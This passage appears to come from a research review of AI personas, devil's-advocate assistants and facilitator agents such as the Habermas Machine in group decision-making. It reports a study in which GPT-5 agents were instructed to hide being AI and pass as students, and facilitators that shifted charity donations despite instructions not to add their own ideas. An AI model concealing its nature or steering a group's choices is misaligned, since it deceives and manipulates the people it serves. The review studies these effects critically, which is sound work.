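| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Every model performed worse with an expert persona, and matching the expert to the subject made little difference, so the harm seems to come from having a persona at all. Hu and colleagues suggest that the extra instructions put the model into a mode better suited to following instructions than to recalling facts. Longer persona descriptions reduced performance more than short ones, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

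The largest drops probably overstate the loss of knowledge. Llama's score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on a four-option test. Losing knowledge alone would not push a score below chance, so the persona may have disrupted how the model gave its answers.

The same personas improved some other work, such as writing and extracting information from a text. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, found a similar trade-off when they put 1,140 open-ended questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. When software chose the most suitable of 38 expert personas for each question, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92 out of 5, and the score for clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. The personas made answers slightly better on requests for advice and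 worse on requests to explain a concept. Another AI model gave all these scores, so the accuracy figure is a judgement rather than a count of correct answers.

None of these tests used a model close to the 2026 frontier, where the size of the effect could well be different. For the models tested, an expert persona is an unreliable way to get more correct answers, but it makes answers sound more expert, which could raise users' trust.

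### Changing the tone and changing the task

Sometimes a trained persona changes only the tone. Maiya and colleagues asked models trained with different personas where to buy steroids. The sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone, but all declined to help. Personality traits can also affect ability. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), models steered towards high openness beat those steered towards low openness on seven of eight benchmarks. Researchers have also found that models made more mistakes after being trained to be warm.

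Roles that change the task need a different test. When Hu and colleagues gave models a "safety monitor" persona, the models refused 70.9% of harmful requests on one benchmark, up from 53.2%. This counts as a success only because the role was to refuse such requests. A devil's advocate could fail a quiz by arguing the opposing side, as it is meant to, so researchers have to look at the decisions people reach after exchanging messages with it.

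The Amazon coding agents fall in between, since their personas changed how they worked but not what they had to produce. Fourteen professional developers each used all three versions of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, to refactor code, which means making it easier to read and maintain without changing what it does. The figures below are averages per session, except in the first and last rows.

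| | No added persona | Cautious Guardian | Decision Builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with passing tests | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Alternatives proposed | 2.21 | 1.07 | 2.64 |
| Validation steps | 3.00 | 5.00 | 2.86 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 3.07 | 6.79 | 2.71 |
| Average trust rating | 3.43 | 3.93 | 3.36 |

The personas did not change task success, but the tasks were so easy that every version succeeded every time. So the results don't show whether the Guardian's extra checks would catch more errors in harder work.

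The large differences in behaviour are also less surprising given the written instructions, which asked the Guardian for one approach and the Decision Builder for two or three. The agents proposed an average of 1.07 and 2.64 respectively. This shows that the model followed specific instructions well, but simply asking for high conscientiousness might not have had the same effect.

The differences in average trust were not statistically significant, but with 14 people the study could have been too small to detect a real difference. Individual reactions varied a lot. Seven developers preferred the Decision Builder, but about four saw its confidence as recklessness and lost trust in it. Three preferred the Guardian, and about as many found it too thorough.

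## Does a devil's-advocate assistant improve decisions?

The Catholic Church introduced the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and dropped the post in 1983 (*How to Make the Best Decisions*, Spirituality & Health, 2018). When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited one of her fiercest real critics, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against her. Psychologists have spent decades studying both people assigned to object and people who sincerely disagree. Their results are a useful guide to what happens when a language model plays devil's advocate.

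### Human devil's advocates

Devil's advocacy performed well in several early tests. A 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, cited in De Dreu and Weingart (2003), found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who were not. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, gave groups a case problem. Those with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than those using an expert-based method with no built-in conflict.

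Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that role-played dissent could replace sincere dissent. In a study she began in 1998, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed a personal injury case by computer. Every participant favoured low compensation, and the messages they saw from the others were scripted. In some groups, one of the others argued for a high award as a sincere opinion, while in other groups that person made the same argument, word for word, as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request.

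Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending the view they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether it would help if the advocate believed the assigned position. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with an accomplice who typed from a script. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with her assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Only sincere dissent led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. The advocate who believed her own arguments did no better than the other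 two, although the only difference between her and the sincere dissenter was that the experimenter had asked her to play the role.

Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone who is acting, because they can't tell how much the person believes what they are saying and have no reason to try to change that person's mind.

Neither experiment's task had a right answer, so both measured thoughts and ideas rather than correct decisions. Nemeth also writes that a devil's advocate seems to do the reverse of what people hope, but she compares it with sincere dissent, which doesn't show that the groups would have done better with no dissent. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) found that role-played dissent made groups' search for information less one-sided, but genuine disagreement did so more. This fits most of the evidence from human groups, where a devil's advocate is often better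 than having nobody object but worse than a colleague who really disagrees.

### Does a machine have the same weakness?

People who have to play devil's advocate with their colleagues may worry about their place in the group, and may argue half-heartedly for a view they don't hold. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) suggest that a language model could take the role without putting anyone's standing at risk, and could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints".

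It is doubtful that a devil's-advocate assistant's dissent is genuine, since the model would have attacked the opposite belief just as readily, and users who know its role can work this out. Nemeth's participants read the same text on a screen whether the dissent was sincere or not, so the difference came from what they believed about the person behind it. If the same is true of chatbots, giving the model better arguments would not remove the weakness of assigned dissent.

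This may not be true of chatbots, because people might not expect an AI to have convictions and so might judge its objections purely on their content. A direct test would compare an AI that plays devil's advocate with one that presents the same objection as its own assessment. The experiments described here are less direct.

### Chiang and colleagues' experiment

Chiang and colleagues tested an AI devil's advocate in groups that also received advice from a second AI. Their 350 participants formed 120 groups, mostly of three people, and predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant first read a defendant's profile and made a prediction alone. Group members then saw a prediction from a conventional statistical model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a text chat and made their final individual predictions. The majority view became the group's decision.

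The researchers had deliberately given RiskComp a blind spot by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult crimes out of its training data. In the experiment, it predicted correctly for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. Each group judged eight defendants, two of them from the blind spot, so RiskComp would get about 4.5 of the eight right on average, barely better than tossing a coin. The participants had reason to expect more, because RiskComp had got six out of eight right in a practice round that included no defendants from the blind spot.

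The devil's advocates ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, and the researchers varied two features of them in a two-by-two design. One was the target: the agent challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the view that most of the group had started with. The other was interactivity. A static agent posted three critiques of under 20 words each at the start of the discussion and then said nothing more. An interactive agent stayed in the chat, and after each message from a participant the model worked through up to three steps:

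1. Classify the intent. The message is an analysis of the case, a question to the group, or neither. The agent ignores everything except analysis.
2. Classify the stance. If the writer disagrees with the agent's target, the agent stays silent.
3. Object. If the writer agrees with the target, the model reads the whole discussion so far and writes one or two sentences challenging the writer's reasoning.

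Suppose RiskComp predicts that a man will reoffend, and the agent's job is to challenge RiskComp. One group member writes that the man's three earlier convictions make another likely, and the agent asks whether they are recent enough to matter. Another writes that his last offence was minor, so he will probably stay out of trouble. The agent doesn't reply, even if this argument is weak. It challenges only arguments that support RiskComp's prediction, whether or not the prediction is right, so its objections alone are not evidence that the prediction is wrong.

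The table compares each version with 24 groups that had no devil's advocate.

| | Challenged RiskComp | Challenged the group's majority |
|---|---|---|
| Static agent | 28 groups, no significant change in accuracy | 23 groups, no significant change in accuracy |
| Interactive agent | 28 groups, accuracy up by 0.135 (p = 0.047) | 17 groups, no significant change in accuracy |

The figure of 0.135 is not a percentage. Groups saw different defendants, some harder than others, so the researchers adjusted each result for how other groups had done on the same defendant:

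standardised score = (group's result − average result for that defendant) / standard deviation for that defendant

Each group scores 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.5. The gain is therefore at most about 7 percentage points, or one more correct decision in every 15. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.269 standard deviations, or from practically nothing to about 13 points.

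### What happened when the adviser was wrong

A devil's advocate is mainly meant to stop people following an AI adviser's bad advice. None of the four agents significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. Groups with interactive agents may have followed wrong advice slightly less often than groups with static ones (p = 0.063), with a similar but unreliable trend for defendants in the blind spot. The gain in accuracy came mainly from ordinary cases.

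Chiang and colleagues describe the gain as an increase in appropriate reliance, which is fair in a yes-or-no task. But the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from accepting more right advice or rejecting more wrong advice, because neither was significantly more common in groups with the interactive agent that challenged RiskComp.

One static agent even raised the flaw, asking the group, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" Nobody could answer, because neither the agent nor the group had information about RiskComp's training data. The researchers suggest giving future agents that kind of information. This looks more promising than improving their debating style, since an agent that knew where an adviser was weak could object most strongly in those cases.

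Groups with the static agent that challenged RiskComp also seemed to follow RiskComp slightly more often when it was right (p = 0.062). This could just as easily be chance, but perhaps having to answer weak objections left people more convinced, much as facing a devil's advocate did for Nemeth's participants.

### How fragile is the result?

The evidence for the accuracy gain is weak. The p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the study compared four agents with the same control group. If none of the agents had any effect, the chance that at least one would pass the threshold by luck would be about 19% for independent comparisons, and somewhat lower here because of the shared control group. A standard correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125.

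The four agents didn't clearly differ from one another either. Groups with interactive agents were no more accurate overall than groups with static ones, and challenging RiskComp was only marginally better than challenging the majority (p = 0.064). The fact that only one version passed the threshold doesn't show that it was better than the others. The experiment is weak evidence that a devil's advocate improves decisions, but it is a good reason to run a larger one. Agents can also help groups in ways other than objecting. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 26 of 46 groups with an AI facilitator decided correctly, compared with 15 of 46 without one.

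Groups whose interactive agent challenged RiskComp were the most accurate, but they rated their own performance at 4.11 out of 5, the lowest rating in any condition. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups with no devil's advocate. Their discussions were also about 200 words longer. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made people uncomfortable even while it helped them. Participants rated the interactive agents as more collaborative and of higher quality than the static ones, so the discomfort seems to have lowered their ratings of their teammates more than their ratings of the agent.

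Some of the friction came from the limits of GPT-3.5. The agents repeated themselves until people stopped listening ("Let the devil dance by its own", one participant wrote) and kept asking about facts that weren't in the profiles. A current model would probably do less of both.

### When the dissenter is the most junior person

Everyone in those groups had equal standing, but in a workplace, the person with doubts may have the most to lose by voicing them. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, recreated this with 48 Korean participants in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured safe choices and the junior's favoured bold ones. The juniors also believed that the seniors could withhold part of their pay.

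Each group chose someone to promote and a contractor to hire, with a GPT-4o agent taking part in one of the two tasks. About every eight messages, the agent summed up the emerging consensus and gently questioned it. People were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when the agent took part, and the juniors' ratings improved most.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* covers 96 people in 24 groups and adds a second agent that also produced counterarguments. The junior member could send this agent private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. Only the junior member knew this. The agent that only produced counterarguments worked as it did in the earlier experiment, and the participants may overlap, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

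| Juniors' average ratings (1–7) | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI relaying the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was meant to increase psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without being punished, but juniors felt less safe. Several had hoped their view would carry more weight if it came from the AI, then watched the seniors dismiss it. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior explained. In Nemeth's terms, the relay made a sincere objection look role-played.

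The researchers also report that the relay increased juniors' participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors sent about as many messages as before. They typed more, an average of 709 characters compared with 578 without AI, but no difference between the versions remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper's text also contradicts its regression table on whether the significant increase was among the seniors or the juniors.

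Plain counterarguments did better, but only on some measures. Juniors were more satisfied but didn't feel safer. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference 80% of the time across the study, and the tasks had no right answer, so the ratings don't show that the agent improved any decision. Helping a junior stop feeling like the only person who disagrees has some value. But if an agent makes people happier with a process in which they still have little influence, a manager could mistake their satisfaction for a sign that the process is fairer.

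### A contrarian that passed as a student

Lee's seniors could discount the agent because they knew it was an AI. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, hid this from their participants. They asked 217 university students to discuss for ten minutes whether a self-driving car should put its passenger first, put pedestrians first or treat all lives equally. Some groups had three people, and others had two people and an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5. The agent's persona was either supportive and consensus-seeking or sceptical and contrarian.

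Most students thought that everyone in the chat was a student. The AI agents had instructions not to mention being an AI, and their messages contained small imperfections and arrived at irregular intervals. In the contrarian groups, 24% of students detected the agent, compared with 29% in the supportive groups. The researchers told everyone about the agents afterwards.

The concealment makes this an indirect test of Nemeth's explanation. Most students had no reason to think the contrarian was playing a part. If dissent works because people believe it is sincere, the agent should have been more likely to improve the discussion than an openly artificial one.

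The contrarian agent made almost no difference to the quality of argument. People backed up or qualified 76% of their claims on average in human-only groups and 77% in groups with the contrarian. In groups with the supportive agent, which encouraged people, the average was 86%, significantly higher than in the human-only groups (p = 0.028).

This counts somewhat against the idea that perceived sincerity is enough, but there are other explanations. People already supported most of their claims, which left limited room for improvement. The groups with an agent had two people instead of three, so any comparison with the human-only groups mixes the effects of persona and group size. And Nemeth stresses dissenters who persistently hold a position, whereas this agent mainly questioned ideas and introduced alternatives.

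Jin and colleagues also conclude that the contrarian modestly broadened the moral considerations people raised, but their result looks more like a change of emphasis. Students in groups with the contrarian used relatively more language about care, which already dominated every discussion, and less about authority.

About a fifth of the students changed their answer after the discussion. The estimated rate was 30% with the contrarian, 21% with the supportive agent and 17% in human-only groups. These differences were not statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a real effect.

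Even if a hidden contrarian had worked well, a product could not ethically copy it, because the contrarian would seem sincere only if the product deceived users about who was objecting. The researchers say that transparency and informed consent are essential in real classrooms.

### Objecting and asking

A devil's advocate might help only because it makes people stop and think again, which a sheet of written questions can also do. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, tested both. They asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, a third of the students reviewed their own work, and another third followed written prompts about conflicts between the people the site serves. The rest received eight blunt objections, in two rounds, from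 an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each objection gave the view of a particular group, such as city staff or older residents. The researchers adapted the written prompts from the agent's instructions, so the students with prompts and those with the agent worked from the same ideas.

| Average per student | Own review | Written prompts | AI objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
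| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes the design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students given the agent or the written prompts edited and reconsidered significantly more than those who reviewed their own work. The agent did not do significantly better than the prompts on either measure, so most of the benefit seems to come from thinking about conflicting interests, with or without an AI.

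The agent's advantage was that its objections were specific. Five students who used the agent rewrote ideas, compared with one who used written prompts. When the agent pointed out that residents might feel their effort was wasted if the site merged their reports automatically, one student changed the design to add the residents' names to the existing report. Three students with written prompts neither added nor revised anything, and one of them said it would take a day or two to work out what the tensions were.

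It is unclear whether the extra editing improved the designs. No outside judges rated them, and the students' own ratings of how well they had met the brief did not differ significantly. Some students felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the agent. Han and Martelaro see a danger in this, since invented objections aren't evidence of how common or important a concern is among real residents. Another student felt discouraged because the agent had criticised every part of the design.

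A Socratic assistant can ask questions without opposing anyone. This might avoid the problem of sincerity, because an open question doesn't assert a belief. In one encouraging trial, by Xi and colleagues, students did better on research projects with a Socratic agent. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people get better at spotting flawed claims when asked questions designed to make them reason about a model's answer. These differ from clarifying questions, which an assistant asks before answering to find out what the user wants.

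The devil's-advocate experiments don't show whether asking questions works better than raising objections, because their agents did both. Chiang and colleagues told their interactive agents to use Socratic questioning, and Lee and colleagues had theirs deliver counterarguments in a Socratic style. A cleaner experiment would give some groups an agent that questions arguments on every side and others an agent that challenges only one side.

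## What do synthesiser and facilitator agents do for a group?

A devil's advocate adds objections to a discussion, whereas synthesiser and facilitator agents mostly work with what the members already think and know. They do three jobs that are easy to confuse. They summarise what people said, including where they differ. They write group statements in words the members will accept, which may mean leaving out what divides them. They also manage discussions, deciding when to step in and whom to ask while people are still talking.

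The charity considering a four-day week could use an assistant for all three jobs. A summary would include the two helpline workers' worry about Friday callers. A group statement might read "We support a four-day week as long as callers can still reach us." A facilitator might ask the bookkeeper what a trial should measure. Researchers have to test each job separately, because a summary can be accurate without pleasing anyone, and even a statement that everyone likes can leave the question unsettled.

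### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The best-known synthesiser agent is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members interacted privately with the machine and never spoke to one another. The machine consists of two language models, both adapted from DeepMind's Chinchilla, which is now very old.

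1. **Collect opinions.** Each member has five minutes to write between 10 and 200 words.
2. **Draft statements.** One model reads all the opinions and writes a set of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. **Predict rankings.** The other model has learned from earlier participants' rankings. It estimates how much each member would agree with each candidate, judging by that member's written opinion.
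4. **Aggregate.** A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the top candidates. The members then rank these themselves, and the winner becomes the first group statement.
5. **Take critiques and revise.** Each member privately criticises the statement. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 with the critiques added, and the members choose between the first statement and the revised one.

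The voting rule matters because the most acceptable statement may be few people's first choice. Suppose five of the charity's staff take part and the machine has three drafts to choose from.

| Predicted ranking, best to worst | Members |
|---|---|
| Switch now, run a trial, keep five days | 2 |
| Keep five days, run a trial, switch now | 2 |
| Run a trial, switch now, keep five days | 1 |

Only one person ranks the trial first, so it would come last if the machine counted only first choices. But three of the five prefer the trial to switching now, and three prefer it to keeping five days. The machine can use the Schulze method, which picks the option that beats every other in head-to-head comparisons and has a further procedure for cases where no option does. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful because a language model can easily write the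 same statement several times.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, reports that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement. It is also a weak point because the model guesses the votes. If it misreads people who write in non-standard English, their votes count for less. The follow-up suggests showing members their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

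### How well the statements did

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a modest advantage over amateurs at writing a first draft, since there was no critique stage and the mediators, who had some training and could earn a bonus for each winning statement, were not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

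A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The panel saw no clear difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summed up the opinions, or in whether they included the minority view.

The critiques seem to have helped. Members preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64% to 68% of choices. They might have preferred it simply because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received them for only some of the statements. Groups ranked those statements higher.

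Members' own views also converged. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 (80 − 20). Scores rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change when people only read one another's opinions, with no group statement. But views converged similarly when a human mediator's statement won. A good statement may bring people together whoever writes it, and the AI's main advantage may be that it can write one in seconds.

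The team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony. The machine also does not check facts, so if participants share a mistake, it can repeat that mistake in a well-written group statement.

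### What happened to minority views

Dissenters' views carried more weight in the statements after the critiques. The researchers used software to place every opinion and statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", then estimated how strongly each camp had influenced the statement. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 after the critiques.

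The minority did less well in the discussion as a whole, gaining supporters in 20% to 26% of rounds, compared with 29% to 32% for the majority. The weights also measure only where a statement falls between the two camps, so a vague statement halfway between them would give the minority a weight of about 0.5 without containing any of its arguments.

Models that summarise opinions without a simulated election seem to represent minority views less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions from people in the United States and found that their summaries consistently under-represented minority positions. The order in which a model received the opinions also affected the result. A specially trained AI judge scored the summaries, but its ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48, where 1 is perfect), so the size of the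 gap is uncertain.

Larger groups would make the problem harder. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues concede that seeking endorsement from thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. They propose splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements in two further rounds. An advantage is that people could check each stage. But a view held by 100 people, one at each table, might drop out of every statement in the first round.

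### Is agreement the right goal?

Critics of the Habermas Machine have objected to its purpose as well as its accuracy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never said discussion should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for.

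Palomo Hernández's point seems right, and it applies to every synthesiser, because no way of combining opinions is neutral. The machine's designers partly answer Volpe's point by saying that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of a "settled disagreement" without sharing all of it. But they trained the machine to maximise endorsement, which doesn't reward it for spelling out a disagreement that people would rather not read about.

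### Why sharing more facts did not produce better choices

The Habermas Machine was built for questions of opinion, but managing a discussion matters most when there is a right answer and each member knows only part of what the group needs. Psychologists study this with the hidden-profile task, in which each member's information points to the wrong option and the group can identify the right one only by combining what its members know. Groups often fail because they spend their time discussing facts that everyone already has.

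In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave such a task to 1,475 people in 281 groups. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each city had ten facts, and its score was the number of good facts minus the number of bad ones.

| | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on all the facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
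| Score on each member's own facts | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Anyone relying only on their own facts would have chosen Myloria, so a vote before the discussion would probably have been nearly unanimous and wrong. Some groups had a facilitator based on GPT-4o that posted a message every 90 seconds. Its instructions were to make sure that everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons. Its only information about the cities came from what people typed. Other groups had an untrained human facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, or no help.

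| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every member shared a fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Groups that would have chosen Eldoron by adding up the facts they mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, without sending more messages. This may be partly because the AI called on people by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Yet its groups did not choose Eldoron more often. The differences in the middle row are small enough that they could be due to chance, so they don't show that the facilitator did harm either.

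Much of the failure happened when groups weighed the facts they had, as the last row shows. Even without help, 60% of groups mentioned enough facts to identify Eldoron, but only 31% chose it. The AI facilitator raised that 60% only to 63%, so the extra facts rarely changed which city the evidence favoured.

The groups weighed the facts about the two cities unevenly. Alsobay and colleagues estimated that each extra fact raised in favour of Eldoron multiplied the odds of choosing it over Myloria by about 1.5, while each extra fact in favour of Myloria divided those odds by about 2.1. On these figures, a facilitator who drew out one more good fact about each city would make the group slightly less likely to choose Eldoron, the right answer. This is probably because everyone had started out favouring Myloria and gave more weight to facts about it.

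Time may also have mattered, since listing facts left the group less time to compare them. The researchers had not asked the facilitator to recommend a city because they wanted the group to make its own decision. A facilitator that added up the points and named the leading city might have done better, but it would have been acting as an adviser, and the group might have relied on it too much.

### A later facilitator that did help

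*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, the November 2026 experiment in which groups decided better with an AI facilitator, also used a hidden-profile task. Its 138 three-person groups chose among candidates for a university post. After each message, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100 how much each of three steps would help: summarising, prompting a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate against an emerging consensus. It acted only if the best score was above 70. One version wrote to the whole group and another to each member privately, and the same number of groups chose correctly with each version.

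Several differences could explain why this facilitator succeeded and the earlier one did not. It used a newer model, chose when to intervene and challenged early agreement. The task was also clearer because participants knew that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Groups choosing a city had to judge for themselves how much humidity or friendly residents mattered.

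The way the researchers counted successes may also have contributed to the gain. A group was correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, while Alsobay and colleagues counted the majority's choice. Groups with an AI facilitator were much more likely to agree unanimously, and sent about 60% more messages expressing agreement. Some of the gain may therefore come from persuading one member to agree with two who were already right. The results on information sharing are consistent with this explanation. Groups with the group-wide facilitator shared 2.3 private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with the private version shared only 1.9, which was not a significant increase, but did just as well as those with the group-wide version.

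### Who gained when groups gave away real money

Google DeepMind researchers studied group decisions with no right answer but real consequences. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each round, members proposed a split among three of the charities, discussed it for five minutes and gave their final splits privately. Groups that agreed more had more influence over where the money went.

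One study, with 204 people, compared three models as facilitators. The other, with 675, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in two roles and included rounds with no facilitator. As a summariser, it restated views and pointed out common themes. As a "principles-based" facilitator, it checked for problems such as hasty agreement or a silent member, and asked questions when it found one.

| Average per round (675 people) | No facilitator | Summariser | Principles-based |
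|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement (0–100 scale) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Messages typed by members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages (higher is less equal) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, because the typical group without a facilitator already agreed completely by the end.

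The facilitators changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-based facilitator and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. Both had instructions not to introduce their own ideas. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the facilitators often repeated unusual proposals, which made passing suggestions look like serious options.

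One discussion shows how this could happen. A member called Bear had given two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another, Alligator, had split everything between the animal charities but added "I can definitely change". The facilitator restated both proposals, and Bear offered to move to 50/50. The facilitator then asked each member in turn whether they were comfortable with 50/50/0. All three said yes within about 90 seconds of Alligator's message, and the orphans' charity got nothing. The facilitator had also invited someone to argue for giving the orphans a small share, and all three members liked animals best, so they might have chosen the same split anyway.

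Repetition probably explains only part of the shift. The larger shift came with the facilitator that mainly asked questions, although the summariser was more likely to restate proposals. The analysis was also exploratory. It shows that some charities gained or lost, but not whose first proposal usually won.

People nevertheless preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure that everyone was heard. The table gives little support for this, since members typed slightly less, participation was about as unequal as before, and ratings of feeling heard did not rise. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". It is a good reason to judge such systems by the quality of the deliberation instead of by user satisfaction, as *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) advises.

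### Combining the answers of several AI agents

A synthesiser can also merge answers from several AI agents, whereas a multi-persona interface would show them side by side. Merging could help if different models notice different things. Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) tested this idea in *The Interaction Tax*, using Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 11 optimisation problems whose answers a program can score, such as packing circles into a space.

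Each model was the best at something, and every team made up of copies of one model scored zero on at least one problem, while the mixed team never did. But when the agents read one another's full answers, their next answers became more alike, with the average distance between them falling about 27% in a single round, from 0.315 to 0.229. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, debate lowered the mixed team's results by 0.078 compared with working independently. It raised the results of same-model teams by 0.012, since they had little variety to lose.

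On five of seven problems, the synthesiser copied the best agent's answer at least 80% of the time, so synthesis also involved little blending. The mixed team avoided the loss only when its members wrote their answers without seeing each other's and a synthesiser then combined them.

The benefit of mixing models nearly vanished when the researchers left out one problem, and they caution that the results may not carry over to open-ended writing or dialogue. Copying the best answer makes sense when a program can identify it. Opinions can't be scored that way, so a synthesiser that worked the same way would pass on the most polished contribution and drop the others. The finding about timing seems more likely to transfer to people, and it supports the Habermas Machine's practice of collecting every opinion before anyone sees a draft.

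### What a smooth synthesis leaves out

Suppose the charity's director receives this summary: "Staff broadly support a four-day week, with some concerns about cover." It would be accurate whether a few people had minor doubts or both helpline workers thought that callers would come to harm. The director can't tell how many people object, who they are or why. Here the objectors answer the phones, so their reasons may deserve more weight than their numbers. The summary also omits the bookkeeper's condition, a trial, which might have won the others over. The director already leans towards yes, so she could easily read the summary as permission.

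A synthesis can show disagreement in several ways. The simplest is to include it in the statement, as in the form given by Tessler and colleagues' follow-up, "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Another is to map the disagreement. *Habermolt* (2026) describes how Pol.is, an online consultation tool, asks people to vote on one another's short statements and groups those who vote alike, so readers can see the camps and what divides them.

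A third approach is to publish a selection of people's own words. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares methods for choosing which opinions to publish, some of which aim to guarantee fair coverage. One such guarantee is justified representation. If n people take part and up to k opinions can be published, any group of at least n / k people who all support the same opinion must include at least one person who supports a published opinion.

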